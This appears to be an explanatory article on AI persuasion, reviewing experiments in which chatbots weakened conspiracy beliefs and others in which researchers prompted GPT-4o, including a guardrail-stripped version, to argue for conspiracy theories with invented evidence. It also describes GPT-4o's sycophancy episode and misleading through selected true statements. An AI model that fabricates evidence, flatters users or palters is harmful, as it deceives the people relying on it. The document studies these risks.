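# AI persuasion that can weaken or entrench beliefs, and whether to govern it as a dual-use capability

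## Capacity, disposition and direction in AI persuasion

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, intend or do. Today the persuader is usually a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages using a large language model, which is trained on an enormous body of text to generate new text. Much of the research concerns conspiracy theories. Psychologists had long treated belief in them as the standard example of a belief that evidence hardly changes, so it would be surprising if a chat of a few minutes could shift it.

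Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reproduce one such chat. The participant, an American adult, was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" (chemicals that aircraft supposedly release under cover of ordinary condensation trails) to control people's behaviour, and rated the claim 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had instructed a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that has since been superseded, to argue for the theory. It endorsed the theory in its opening message and cited classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples. Its later messages added claims of harm to health and ecosystems, and echoed the participant's growing outrage. The participant's messages went from tentative remarks to alarm, and then to a call for everyone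 to stand up and demand change. Afterwards, the participant rated the claim 99. The researchers then disclosed that the chatbot had probably given false information, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one.

Discussions of AI persuasion often conflate three properties that can vary separately, so it is easy to conclude too much from a case like this. Persuasive capacity is how far a system can move a person's beliefs when someone sets it to do so. Default disposition is how a system treats a user's beliefs when nobody has instructed it to persuade. Direction is whether an individual conversation raises or lowers confidence in a given claim, and whether that moves the person toward or away from the truth.

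The direction of the first chemtrails conversation is clear enough. The evidence about capacity is thin, since the case involves only one person, and a 50-point swing makes a good illustration because it is so large. The case is not evidence of default disposition, because both chatbots were following instructions. Someone who typed a worry about aircraft trails into GPT-4o at home might have received a correction, a noncommittal survey of opinions or warm agreement.

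The same caution applies when the persuasion is beneficial. If a chatbot instructed to argue against conspiracy theories weakens belief in them, that is evidence of capacity, but it does not show that chatbots correct users without being instructed to. Conversely, a chatbot that agrees with everyone may not have much power to change anyone's mind.

### Where a chatbot's direction comes from

A language model first learns to predict text, and this stage takes no account of what people think of its answers. Developers therefore add a stage that uses human judgments. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which human labellers rank a model's outputs and developers use the rankings to train the model to favour some kinds of answer over others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process. The model writes responses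 to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

After many rounds of training, the model has a settled manner that no one may have written down. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model drifts toward sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company withdrew it within days because the model had begun to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI concluded that such clicks can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

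The quicker way to control a model is the system prompt, instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's conversation begins and that the user ordinarily does not see. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of the company's rules for model behaviour, a developer tells the model to tutor a pupil in a ninth-grade algebra class. If the developer's instructions conflict with the pupil's, the model should follow the developer's.

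In the chemtrails study, researchers used the same kind of prompt for a different purpose. They instructed the model to build the most compelling possible case that the theory was true, to argue as a confident expert, and to persist if the participant went off topic. They also allowed it to invent evidence. For participants assigned to hear the opposite case, they used the same model and changed only the few words in the prompt that set which side it argued.

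Companies also use system prompts to adjust a model's general manner. During the April 2025 episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the older model, a process that took about a day.

Defaults involve both disposition and direction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines them as starting points that hold until a user or developer asks for something else. Tone can change with the mood of a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity should yield only to an explicit instruction. The 2024 version of the Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI presents these rules partly as a target and does not claim that its models already follow them perfectly, so they are stronger evidence of the disposition the company wants than of the one its models have. OpenAI also promises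 never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover other businesses that build chatbots on the same model and write their own system prompts.

### Why "it works both ways" needs a test

Dual-use knowledge or technology serves both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Costello and colleagues write that persuasive capacity is "fundamentally dual-use". This claim needs experimental testing, even if reversing a prompt only means changing its target. A model's willingness to argue either side on request shows only that it can produce both sets of arguments, not that people find them equally convincing.

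True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so a persuader arguing for the truth has more to work with. If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, the same model should move them further toward true conclusions than toward false ones, which can be called a truth advantage. Some early commentary was hopeful. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, Bonnefon and Bago (2024) welcomed the first large experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories as evidence that AI might do good in a field where most of the worry was about misinformation.

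But a persuader who does not care about truth also has an advantage, because it can invent the document or laboratory result that the listener would find most convincing, while an honest opponent can use only real evidence. The two advantages may roughly cancel, or neither may matter much because people respond to what looks like evidence and cannot check it during a chat. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an experiment in which the same model argues both ways with comparable people, and a measure of belief that detects increases and decreases equally well.

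### Measuring a change of belief

Studies usually ask participants to describe a theory in their own words, and an AI model condenses the description into one sentence. Participants then use a slider to rate their confidence that the sentence is true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). They rate the same sentence again after the conversation, and the difference between the ratings is the change in belief.

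That difference can mislead, because ratings move for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's arguments. People answer carelessly, or think again once they see their own theory summed up in a sentence. Those whom researchers select for high ratings will also tend to give somewhat lower ones the next time, simply because some of them had overshot at the start. A control group deals with this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, assigned believers at random either to a chatbot that argued against their theory or to one that chatted about a neutral topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people in the argued-with group fall from 80 to 60 and those in the neutral group from 80 to 77. The arguments then account for 17 points, and the remaining 3 would have gone anyway. (The journal *Science* has since attached an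 expression of concern to the 2024 article. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the manuscript and the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently. The problem bears on the reported values and leaves the logic of the design intact.)

The chemtrails study compared people who heard the case for their theory with people who heard the case against it, and had no neutral group. This design gives a sound estimate of the difference between the two outcomes, but it is less reliable for comparing the size of the upward and downward effects. Suppose that ratings rise by 3 points whenever people answer the same question twice, and that a chatbot really moves people by 20 points in either direction. The upward effect will look like 23 points and the downward effect like 17. The groups will still differ by 40 points, as they should,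 but two equal effects will seem to differ by 6. Any claim about whether persuasion works equally well in both directions therefore requires measuring this drift or assuming that it is small.

A person's starting belief also limits how far it can move in each direction. On a scale of 0 to 100, someone who begins at 90 can rise by only 10 points but can fall by 90. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who had rated their theory between 25 and 75, which left room for movement both ways. This also let them randomly assign either treatment to the same sort of person. Comparing committed believers with committed sceptics would have mixed the effect of the arguments with every other difference between the two groups. However, results from undecided people may not hold for those who are already convinced.

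### What counts as a conspiracy theory

A slider records whether a person's confidence in a conspiracy theory rose or fell. Whether the person moved toward the truth also depends on whether the theory is false, and the usual definitions leave that open. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as a proposed explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a small group of people acting in secret. On this definition, conspiracy theories are "not necessarily wrong", and Keeley cites Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair as cases in which small groups of powerful people did try to steer events in secret. Even the official account of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing involves a conspiracy, since it says Timothy McVeigh planned the attack with others.

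Most scholars also define conspiracy theories neutrally. Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026), in *How conspiracy theories are defined*, collected 107 academic definitions and found no standard one, though 95 passed no moral or social judgment. The most common features were intention, a coalition of actors, and secrecy. Everyday speech is less neutral. As *Conspiracy Narratives as a Type of Social Myth* points out, people generally stop using the label once they accept that the conspiracy took place, which is why hardly anyone now calls Watergate a conspiracy theory.

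In a definition quoted in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, the psychologists Douglas and Sutton allow that any single conspiracy theory may be true, but hold that conspiracy theories as a group are more likely to be false than other kinds of belief. Costello and colleagues define them more briefly, as theories that attribute events to secret plots by powerful actors. They grant that not all such theories are false, and use them as a stand-in for claims that have little evidence but appeal to many people. This stand-in is reasonable for averages over hundreds of participants and a wide range of theories. It can fail in an individual case, because participants choose their own theories and the chatbot may talk someone out of a true one.

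### Evidence, odds and the chemtrails case

How far should a belief move when new evidence arrives? Probability theory has a standard answer, and it is easiest to follow in odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. A person who is 49% sure has odds of 49 to 51, slightly worse than even. This is the prior, the belief before the evidence. The strength of a piece of evidence is a ratio: how probable that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The rule for combining them is a multiplication:

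new odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose the participant thinks the chatbot's laboratory report of metals in the air is four times as likely if the government sprays chemicals as if it does not. The odds that it sprays then rise from 49:51 to 196:51, which takes the participant's confidence from 49% to about 79%. A participant who knew that aluminium and barium occur in ordinary dust would expect the report either way, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and their confidence would stay at 49%.

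The participant's actual rating of 99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, about 103 times the prior odds. Three independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 4 would together multiply them by 64, and four would multiply them by 256, so four such claims would be enough if the participant believed them all. The claims must be independent, because a chatbot that describes one laboratory finding in four different ways has offered only one piece of evidence.

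The effect of the corrections is harder to explain. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants who heard the case for their theory and then the correction ended on average about 6 points below where they had begun. If the second conversation had merely shown the first chatbot's evidence to be worthless, they should have returned to their starting point. The corrections may have supplied good evidence of their own against the theories, or participants may have held the deception against the theory it was used to support. Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The ratings alone cannot separate these explanations.

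The arithmetic is only approximate, because a slider measures belief imprecisely. Near the top of the scale, moving from 98 to 99 roughly doubles the odds, but few people mean anything that exact by a single point. The rule still shows how a person can reason correctly and reach a false belief. It uses the listener's own estimate of how strong the evidence is, so an invented laboratory report that the listener trusts raises the odds as much as a real one.

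## Conversations with AI that weaken conspiracy beliefs

By the odds rule, a believer who meets good evidence against a conspiracy theory should lose some confidence in it. Psychologists who doubted this argued that people hold conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy needs, such as certainty or control over events, so believers will ignore evidence against them. The weak record of ordinary corrections seemed to support this view. In 2024, Costello and colleagues suggested that the corrections themselves might be the problem. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can accept the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced a particular person. A language model can respond to the evidence each person gives.

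### The 2024 experiments

The study had two main experiments, both on American adults who took online surveys for pay. Participants described a theory, rated it, and explained what had led them to believe it. The researchers analysed only people who described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants in the control group talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. For conversations about the theory, the system prompt contained the participant's reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the participant against the theory. The participant's written account was the opening message, so the model's first reply could directly address that person's evidence. The three rounds took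 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed a neutral topic. The difference was 12.3 points in the second experiment, which reworded the opening question and disabled copying and pasting to make it harder for participants to write their answers with a chatbot. The 20% reduction that news reports usually quote is the drop in the average rating relative to where it started, not the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought it more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group.

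The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their ratings since the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. This makes it less likely that participants were only being polite to the researchers, since someone who gives an obliging answer straight after a chat has little reason to remember and repeat it two months later.

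The effect was smaller among people who considered the belief more important. Among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the estimated effect was 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to about 11. But the effect was not much smaller for politically charged theories than for others. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group, and belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic by 11.8.

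The conversations also weakened belief in theories that participants had not discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the chat. Their average belief in these fell by about 3 points if they had argued with the model over their own theory, and rose by 1.6 points if they had talked about a neutral topic. For theories that a participant had believed beforehand, belief fell by 9.4 points in the first group and 3.3 in the second, and a gap of 5.3 points remained after two months. In the second experiment, which measured intentions, participants whose theory the model had disputed became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest supporting the theory did not clearly change, though few had wanted to protest beforehand.

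The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to see whether the model was persuading people with falsehoods. The fact-checker examined 128 claims from example conversations on each of the 11 main groups of theories, and rated 127 true and one misleading. This suggests the model rarely made things up, but checking claims one at a time cannot show whether it left out true facts that favoured the participant's side.

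About 1.2% of the study's participants, or roughly 26 people, named a theory that is unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and their response differed significantly from everyone else's. But with so few people, the confidence interval for the effect on this group ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the result cannot establish that the model would leave a true belief intact.

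### The correction

*Science* attached its expression of concern to the article in June 2026. Besides the inconsistent screening, Phelan reported that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had brought the problems to the journal themselves. Costello said that no finding or conclusion would change, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

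In September 2026 the three researchers posted corrected files in the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Consistent screening leaves 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, or 2,094 in total, compared with the 2,190 reported in the article. Of these 2,094, 2,044 have belief ratings from both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The 16.8 and 12.3 points and the other exact figures from the 2024 article predate the correction, so they are best read as approximate.

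New samples are a better test than a repaired dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original researchers also reran the experiment on 903 believers with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that belief fell by about 13 points more than in a control group, close to the lower of the two original estimates.

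### Which parts of the conversation matter

A chat with GPT-4 differs from an ordinary correction in many ways. The model's replies are well informed, fluent, long and polite, and people may see it as impartial because it is a machine. To find out which of these features matter, Costello and colleagues ran another experiment, reported in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 believers and eight versions of the conversation. One version closely copied the 2024 design, and each of the others changed a single feature.

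| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The prompt told the model to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | Participants heard that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Overt | Participants heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
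| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the theory before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The prompt forbade evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the baseline. Its prompt told the model to be very persuasive and make clear that it considered the theory false, but to avoid counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of its opening replies, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A typical claim was that the flag on the Moon was held out by a rod along its top edge,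 which answers a popular argument that the landing was a hoax.

The conversation may not have caused all of the remaining 3.8-point fall. The eight-version experiment had no neutral group, but in the later experiment with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

The Overt version also gives evidence on whether participants were trying to please the researchers. If they were, telling them the aim of the conversation should have produced a larger drop. The drop was slightly smaller, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

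Each of these comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. A friendly manner or an appearance of neutrality could therefore add two or three points without the experiment detecting it. The No Facts version removed facts, cited sources and reasoning together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Two further analyses support the experiment's result, but they are weaker evidence because neither relied on random assignment. In the first, the researchers had a language model score the opening replies for persuasion strategies. Replies that relied more on evidence and credible sources were associated with larger drops in belief, while rapport was almost unrelated to them. In the second, participants whose ratings had fallen explained what had persuaded them, and most mentioned facts and logic. However, people do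 not always know why they changed their minds, and they may credit facts because that is more flattering than admitting they were charmed.

A similar pattern holds outside conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite experiments around the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims.

#### A single message and a human name

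The experiment with GPT-5.2 also tested whether people need a conversation. One group read a single message the model wrote in response to their stated reasons, and could not reply. Their belief fell about 10 points more than the control group's, which was 79% of the full conversation's effect. The uncertainty range for that share is 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may contribute a lot or nothing.

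People might also give up conspiracy beliefs because they defer to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 participants in an experiment whose plan they had published before collecting the data. Belief fell by similar amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, which rules out deference to AI as the main cause. But a language model wrote the replies in both cases, so the experiment does not show that a human expert could have written the same replies as quickly.

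Chatbots seem to weaken conspiracy beliefs less in people who distrust AI. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that the effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with low trust. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* draws a stronger conclusion, stated in its full title, that chatbots succeed "Despite Being Perceived as AI".

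If conspiracy beliefs weaken mainly because of the evidence presented, a well-informed person should be able to weaken them too. But nobody can prepare for every theory. Someone who knows the engineering reports on the World Trade Center may know nothing useful about vaccines or the Kennedy assassination, and a believer can usually name some detail that the sceptic has never heard of. The model can provide relevant information about nearly every theory.

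### Comparisons with written corrections

The 2024 article cites an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 273 earlier results for interventions against conspiracy theories. (A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary.) The article's own effects were 1.15 and 0.79. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, partly because many of the earlier studies had other aims, such as protecting people who did not yet believe a theory. The 2024 experiments also admitted only people whose belief ratings were in the upper half of the scale. Their starting ratings varied less, and dividing by a smaller spread produces a larger number. In the baseline version of *Just the Facts*, the 10.9-point fall is 0.70 standard deviations when divided by the spread of the starting ratings, but 0.54 by the method the researchers chose, which averages the spread before and after the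 conversation.

The features that help a chatbot also seem to help ordinary corrections. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis in which Stasielowicz found that corrections work better when they examine specific dates, timelines and numbers than when they encourage general scepticism. They also work better when they offer another explanation of the event, and when they address the same belief that the questionnaire measures. A chatbot can do all three once it has read a participant's reasons.

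Several teams have tried different methods of changing beliefs about election fraud, so these methods can be compared more closely. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A tailored AI conversation reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. This is a weak comparison, since a bare denial gives people no reason to change their minds. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values worked no better than tailoring the information.

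*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes a different approach, an intensive training that took participants through a large volume of politically balanced evidence just before the 2024 election. Most earlier attempts to change these beliefs with information had failed, and most had relied on brief corrections. The training succeeded, as the title indicates, which supports the idea that earlier corrections contained too little evidence. It also suggests that a personal debate is only one way to provide enough evidence.

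A separate team, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), compared articles with chatbot conversations as ways to deliver AI-generated "prebunking" material, which warns people about false claims before they take hold. The participants were registered voters, and the first survey wave included 5,432 of them. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports a positive result from researchers at the same two institutions, Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology. Independent work matters here because the same few researchers ran most of the other experiments.

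### Antisemitic theories

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some of them discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that the researchers had told to debunk it, and the rest went to one of two control groups. The conversations substantially reduced belief in the theory, though beliefs that rest on prejudice should be harder to shift if motives matter more than evidence. They also improved attitudes toward Jews among people whose attitudes had been unfavourable, although the prompt targeted the theory rather than those attitudes.

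ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study and describes the reduction as durable. Its mission gives it an interest in a hopeful result, but preregistration and random assignment left less room for that interest to influence the outcome. The study also found the effect with a model from another company.

### Theories about breaking news

Most conspiracy theories in these studies are old, and language models have been trained on decades of investigation into them. Little such material exists in the first days after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether a chatbot could still persuade people without it. The first included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July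 2024. It took place within days of the attempt, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second followed the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042 people.

Participants either debated their theory with a version of Google's Gemini, argued with it about cats and dogs, or read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event. The debate reduced belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk killing compared with the chat about cats and dogs, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list. The list therefore reduced belief by only about 1 point. However, it was the same for everyone and did not answer anyone's particular suspicions. A message written for each reader might have done much better, as it did in *Just the Facts*.

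When facts were scarce, as in the Trump conversations, the model relied less on factual rebuttal than it did with older theories. It put more weight on how little anyone yet knew, pointed people toward reliable sources and asked them what evidence would change their minds. After the Kirk killing, when more information was available, it argued much as it usually did.

The Trump result may still be consistent with the view that facts are what weaken conspiracy beliefs, because the No Facts prompt had forbidden critical thinking as well as facts. Pointing out that nobody has evidence for a plot is itself an argument from the evidence. That argument may be strong while a theory has little support of its own. The effects were smaller than the 11 to 17 points that the same research group had found for older theories. The shortage of facts may explain the difference, but the newer experiments also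 included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial, so the groups are not directly comparable.

Several outcomes did not move. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there hardly was one. They also had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low. Later effects on other theories were mixed:

- Two months after the first experiment, police found a second gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had debated their theory about the first attack had roughly half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would be hidden from most people.
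- After the Kirk experiment, 872 participants answered questions about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier debate made no significant difference to their suspicions about it.
- The same participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

Dropout also weakens the evidence. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during the debate, three left the unrelated chat and nobody left the list. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the Trump data do not show that the debate worked better than the list, but the Kirk data still do.

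Conversations about breaking news also contained a kind of error that the fact-check of the 2024 conversations had not found. In 34 conversations, Gemini told participants that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered, because the killing was more recent than its training data. Prompting a model to debunk a theory also means assuming the theory is false when investigators may not yet know. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that an unfolding event may turn out to involve a real conspiracy, and hope that debunking would then fail, at least where evidence of the conspiracy is available.

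### Who would have this conversation

The participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so the results do not come only from people who were looking to be corrected. But the participants were paid volunteers, and 56% of them had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over. They also took part away from friends and online groups that might have argued back. Costello and colleagues partly tested the effect of this social support by asking how many people close to each participant shared the theory. Among the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, belief still fell by 7.3 points relative to the control group. People who organise their lives around a theory, or attend events about it, remain largely untested.

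*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found, in the current version of the chemtrails study, that AI prompted to debunk a conspiracy theory also lowers belief among people who start out undecided.

In all of these debunking conversations, the researchers chose the model's goal and raised the conspiracy theory themselves, so the results are evidence of how well the model can persuade, not of how it behaves by default.

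Costello and colleagues doubted that many entrenched believers would seek out a debunking chatbot. They suggested bringing the arguments to people instead, for example through AI-written summaries beside search results or automated replies to social media posts. This is more plausible now that a single message has been shown to work without a conversation. However, the message in the experiment answered a detailed account of the reader's reasons, which the reader had written for the survey. A search query contains only a few words, and a post may give no reasons.

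## The same models told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory

A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories may succeed because it is arguing for the truth, or because it can persuade people of almost anything. Costello and colleagues tested which in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, including the participant in the chemtrails conversation. They told the same models to argue against a theory with some participants (debunking) and for it with others (what they call "bunking").

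As in the chemtrails case, everyone started out unsure, with a rating between 25 and 75, and was randomly assigned to hear one side. Participants described a theory they thought could be either true or false and gave their reasons for belief and for doubt. A language model screened the answers, and people who sounded firmly convinced or dismissive had one chance to try again. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could stop after two messages or send up to ten.

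A fact-checking model with live web access rated 91% of the theories false, 2% true, and the rest in between, so people who came to believe a theory more strongly nearly always moved away from the truth.

### When the model may lie

In the first two experiments, the system prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence for either side. The first used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to remove its guardrails, the training and rules that are supposed to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. Average belief among its 1,092 participants started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points in the bunking group and fell by 12.1 in the debunking group. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with 814 participants, and belief rose by 11.9 points in the bunking group and fell by 12.9 in the debunking group. In both experiments, the difference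 in size between the rise and the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI's guardrails made almost no difference. Based on an automated rating of the opening replies, the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, the same share as the retrained model.

Costello and colleagues left out a neutral group because earlier experiments had found almost no change after an unrelated chat. But if ratings would have drifted down by 1.4 points anyway, as they did among believers in the GPT-5.2 experiment, the retrained model actually raised belief by 15.0 points and lowered it by 10.7. Undecided people probably drift less than people selected for high ratings, so the correction is likely to be smaller than 1.4 points. Without a neutral group, the experiments can show that the two effects are similar but can't establish whether they are equal.

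Although the averages were similar, debunking produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the direction the model was arguing, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Bunking more often produced small changes, persuading many people that there might be something in their theory, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost entirely.

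The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the scale may explain part of the result. The average participant started above the midpoint, so more people probably had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise.

#### How participants rated the two chatbots

Participants liked the chatbot better when it argued for their theory. In the first experiment, they gave the bunking chatbot 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, and the debunking chatbot 5.1. They also rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, but considered the two about equally biased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. The standard GPT-4o produced the same pattern, though the gap in trust was no longer statistically significant. (One sentence in the July 2026 version of the paper,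 which pools the ratings, gives the debunking chatbot the higher scores. The results of the individual experiments and the paper's own summary contradict it, so it is probably a slip.)

Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgment while the bunking chatbot could agree with it. Invented evidence was also almost certain to be new to them. Whatever the reason, people's ratings of a chatbot would be a poor way to tell whether it was misleading them.

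#### Correcting the false claims

As in the chemtrails case, the researchers followed each bunking conversation with a disclosure and corrections from a second chatbot. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level.

This suggests a newly acquired conspiracy belief is easy to reverse, at least within minutes. But the conditions for correction were close to ideal. The correction arrived immediately, came with an admission of deception, and answered the specific claims each person had heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get none of this. Because everyone in the bunking groups received the correction in the same session, the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

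### Telling the model to use only the truth

The third experiment tested a simple safeguard on 818 participants. The researchers again used the standard GPT-4o, but instead of allowing it to lie, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, even if the theory it was defending was false. The model still had to be as persuasive as it could within that limit.

To check whether the model obeyed, the researchers had an AI fact-checker search the web and score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims that scored below 40 as false. The accuracy figures below cover claims that were specific enough to check and relevant to the participant's theory, about 12 or 13 per conversation.

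| Model | Side it argued | Change in belief (points) | Average accuracy of claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained GPT-4o | For | +13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| Retrained GPT-4o | Against | −12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | For | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | Against | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | For | +4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | Against | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

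Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate removed most of its false claims and nearly two-thirds of the bunking effect, but hardly affected debunking. The drop in false claims also showed that GPT-4o could distinguish its true claims from its false ones fairly well.

However, accuracy alone did not make the model more persuasive. When arguing against conspiracy theories, the standard model made far fewer false claims than the retrained one but lowered belief by about the same amount. Participants do not seem to have noticed the difference in accuracy, or at least were not swayed by it.

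#### Why the constraint weakened bunking

The January version of the paper gives more detail, though its figures differ slightly from July's. With the truth constraint, the model tried to argue for the theory in only about 85% of bunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of the others and found that the model often began by defending the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

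The constraint also weakened the model's case when it did comply. Across all bunking conversations in the January analysis, belief rose by 4.8 points. If about 15% of them lowered it by 14.4 points, the others must have raised it by about 8, compared with about 12 for the same model without the constraint. So a little over half of the loss came from weaker arguments, and the rest from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. (The January text describes the effect of complying conversations as 67% smaller than in the second experiment. Eight points is about 67% of 12, so the figure probably describes the share that remained.)

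The theories the model would not defend may have been the hardest to defend, so looking only at conversations in which it complied could be misleading. The researchers therefore had the model write opening replies for both sides of every theory and compared only the theories it would argue both ways. Under the truth constraint, debunking still moved people 3.2 points further than bunking. The confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 6.1 points, so this is only weak evidence of a truth advantage when both sides have to be accurate.

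#### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the constraint, bunking raised belief by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. For example, a model arguing for chemtrails could accurately describe the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, omit that they have no connection with aircraft trails, and let the reader infer that the government is probably doing something similar with aircraft.

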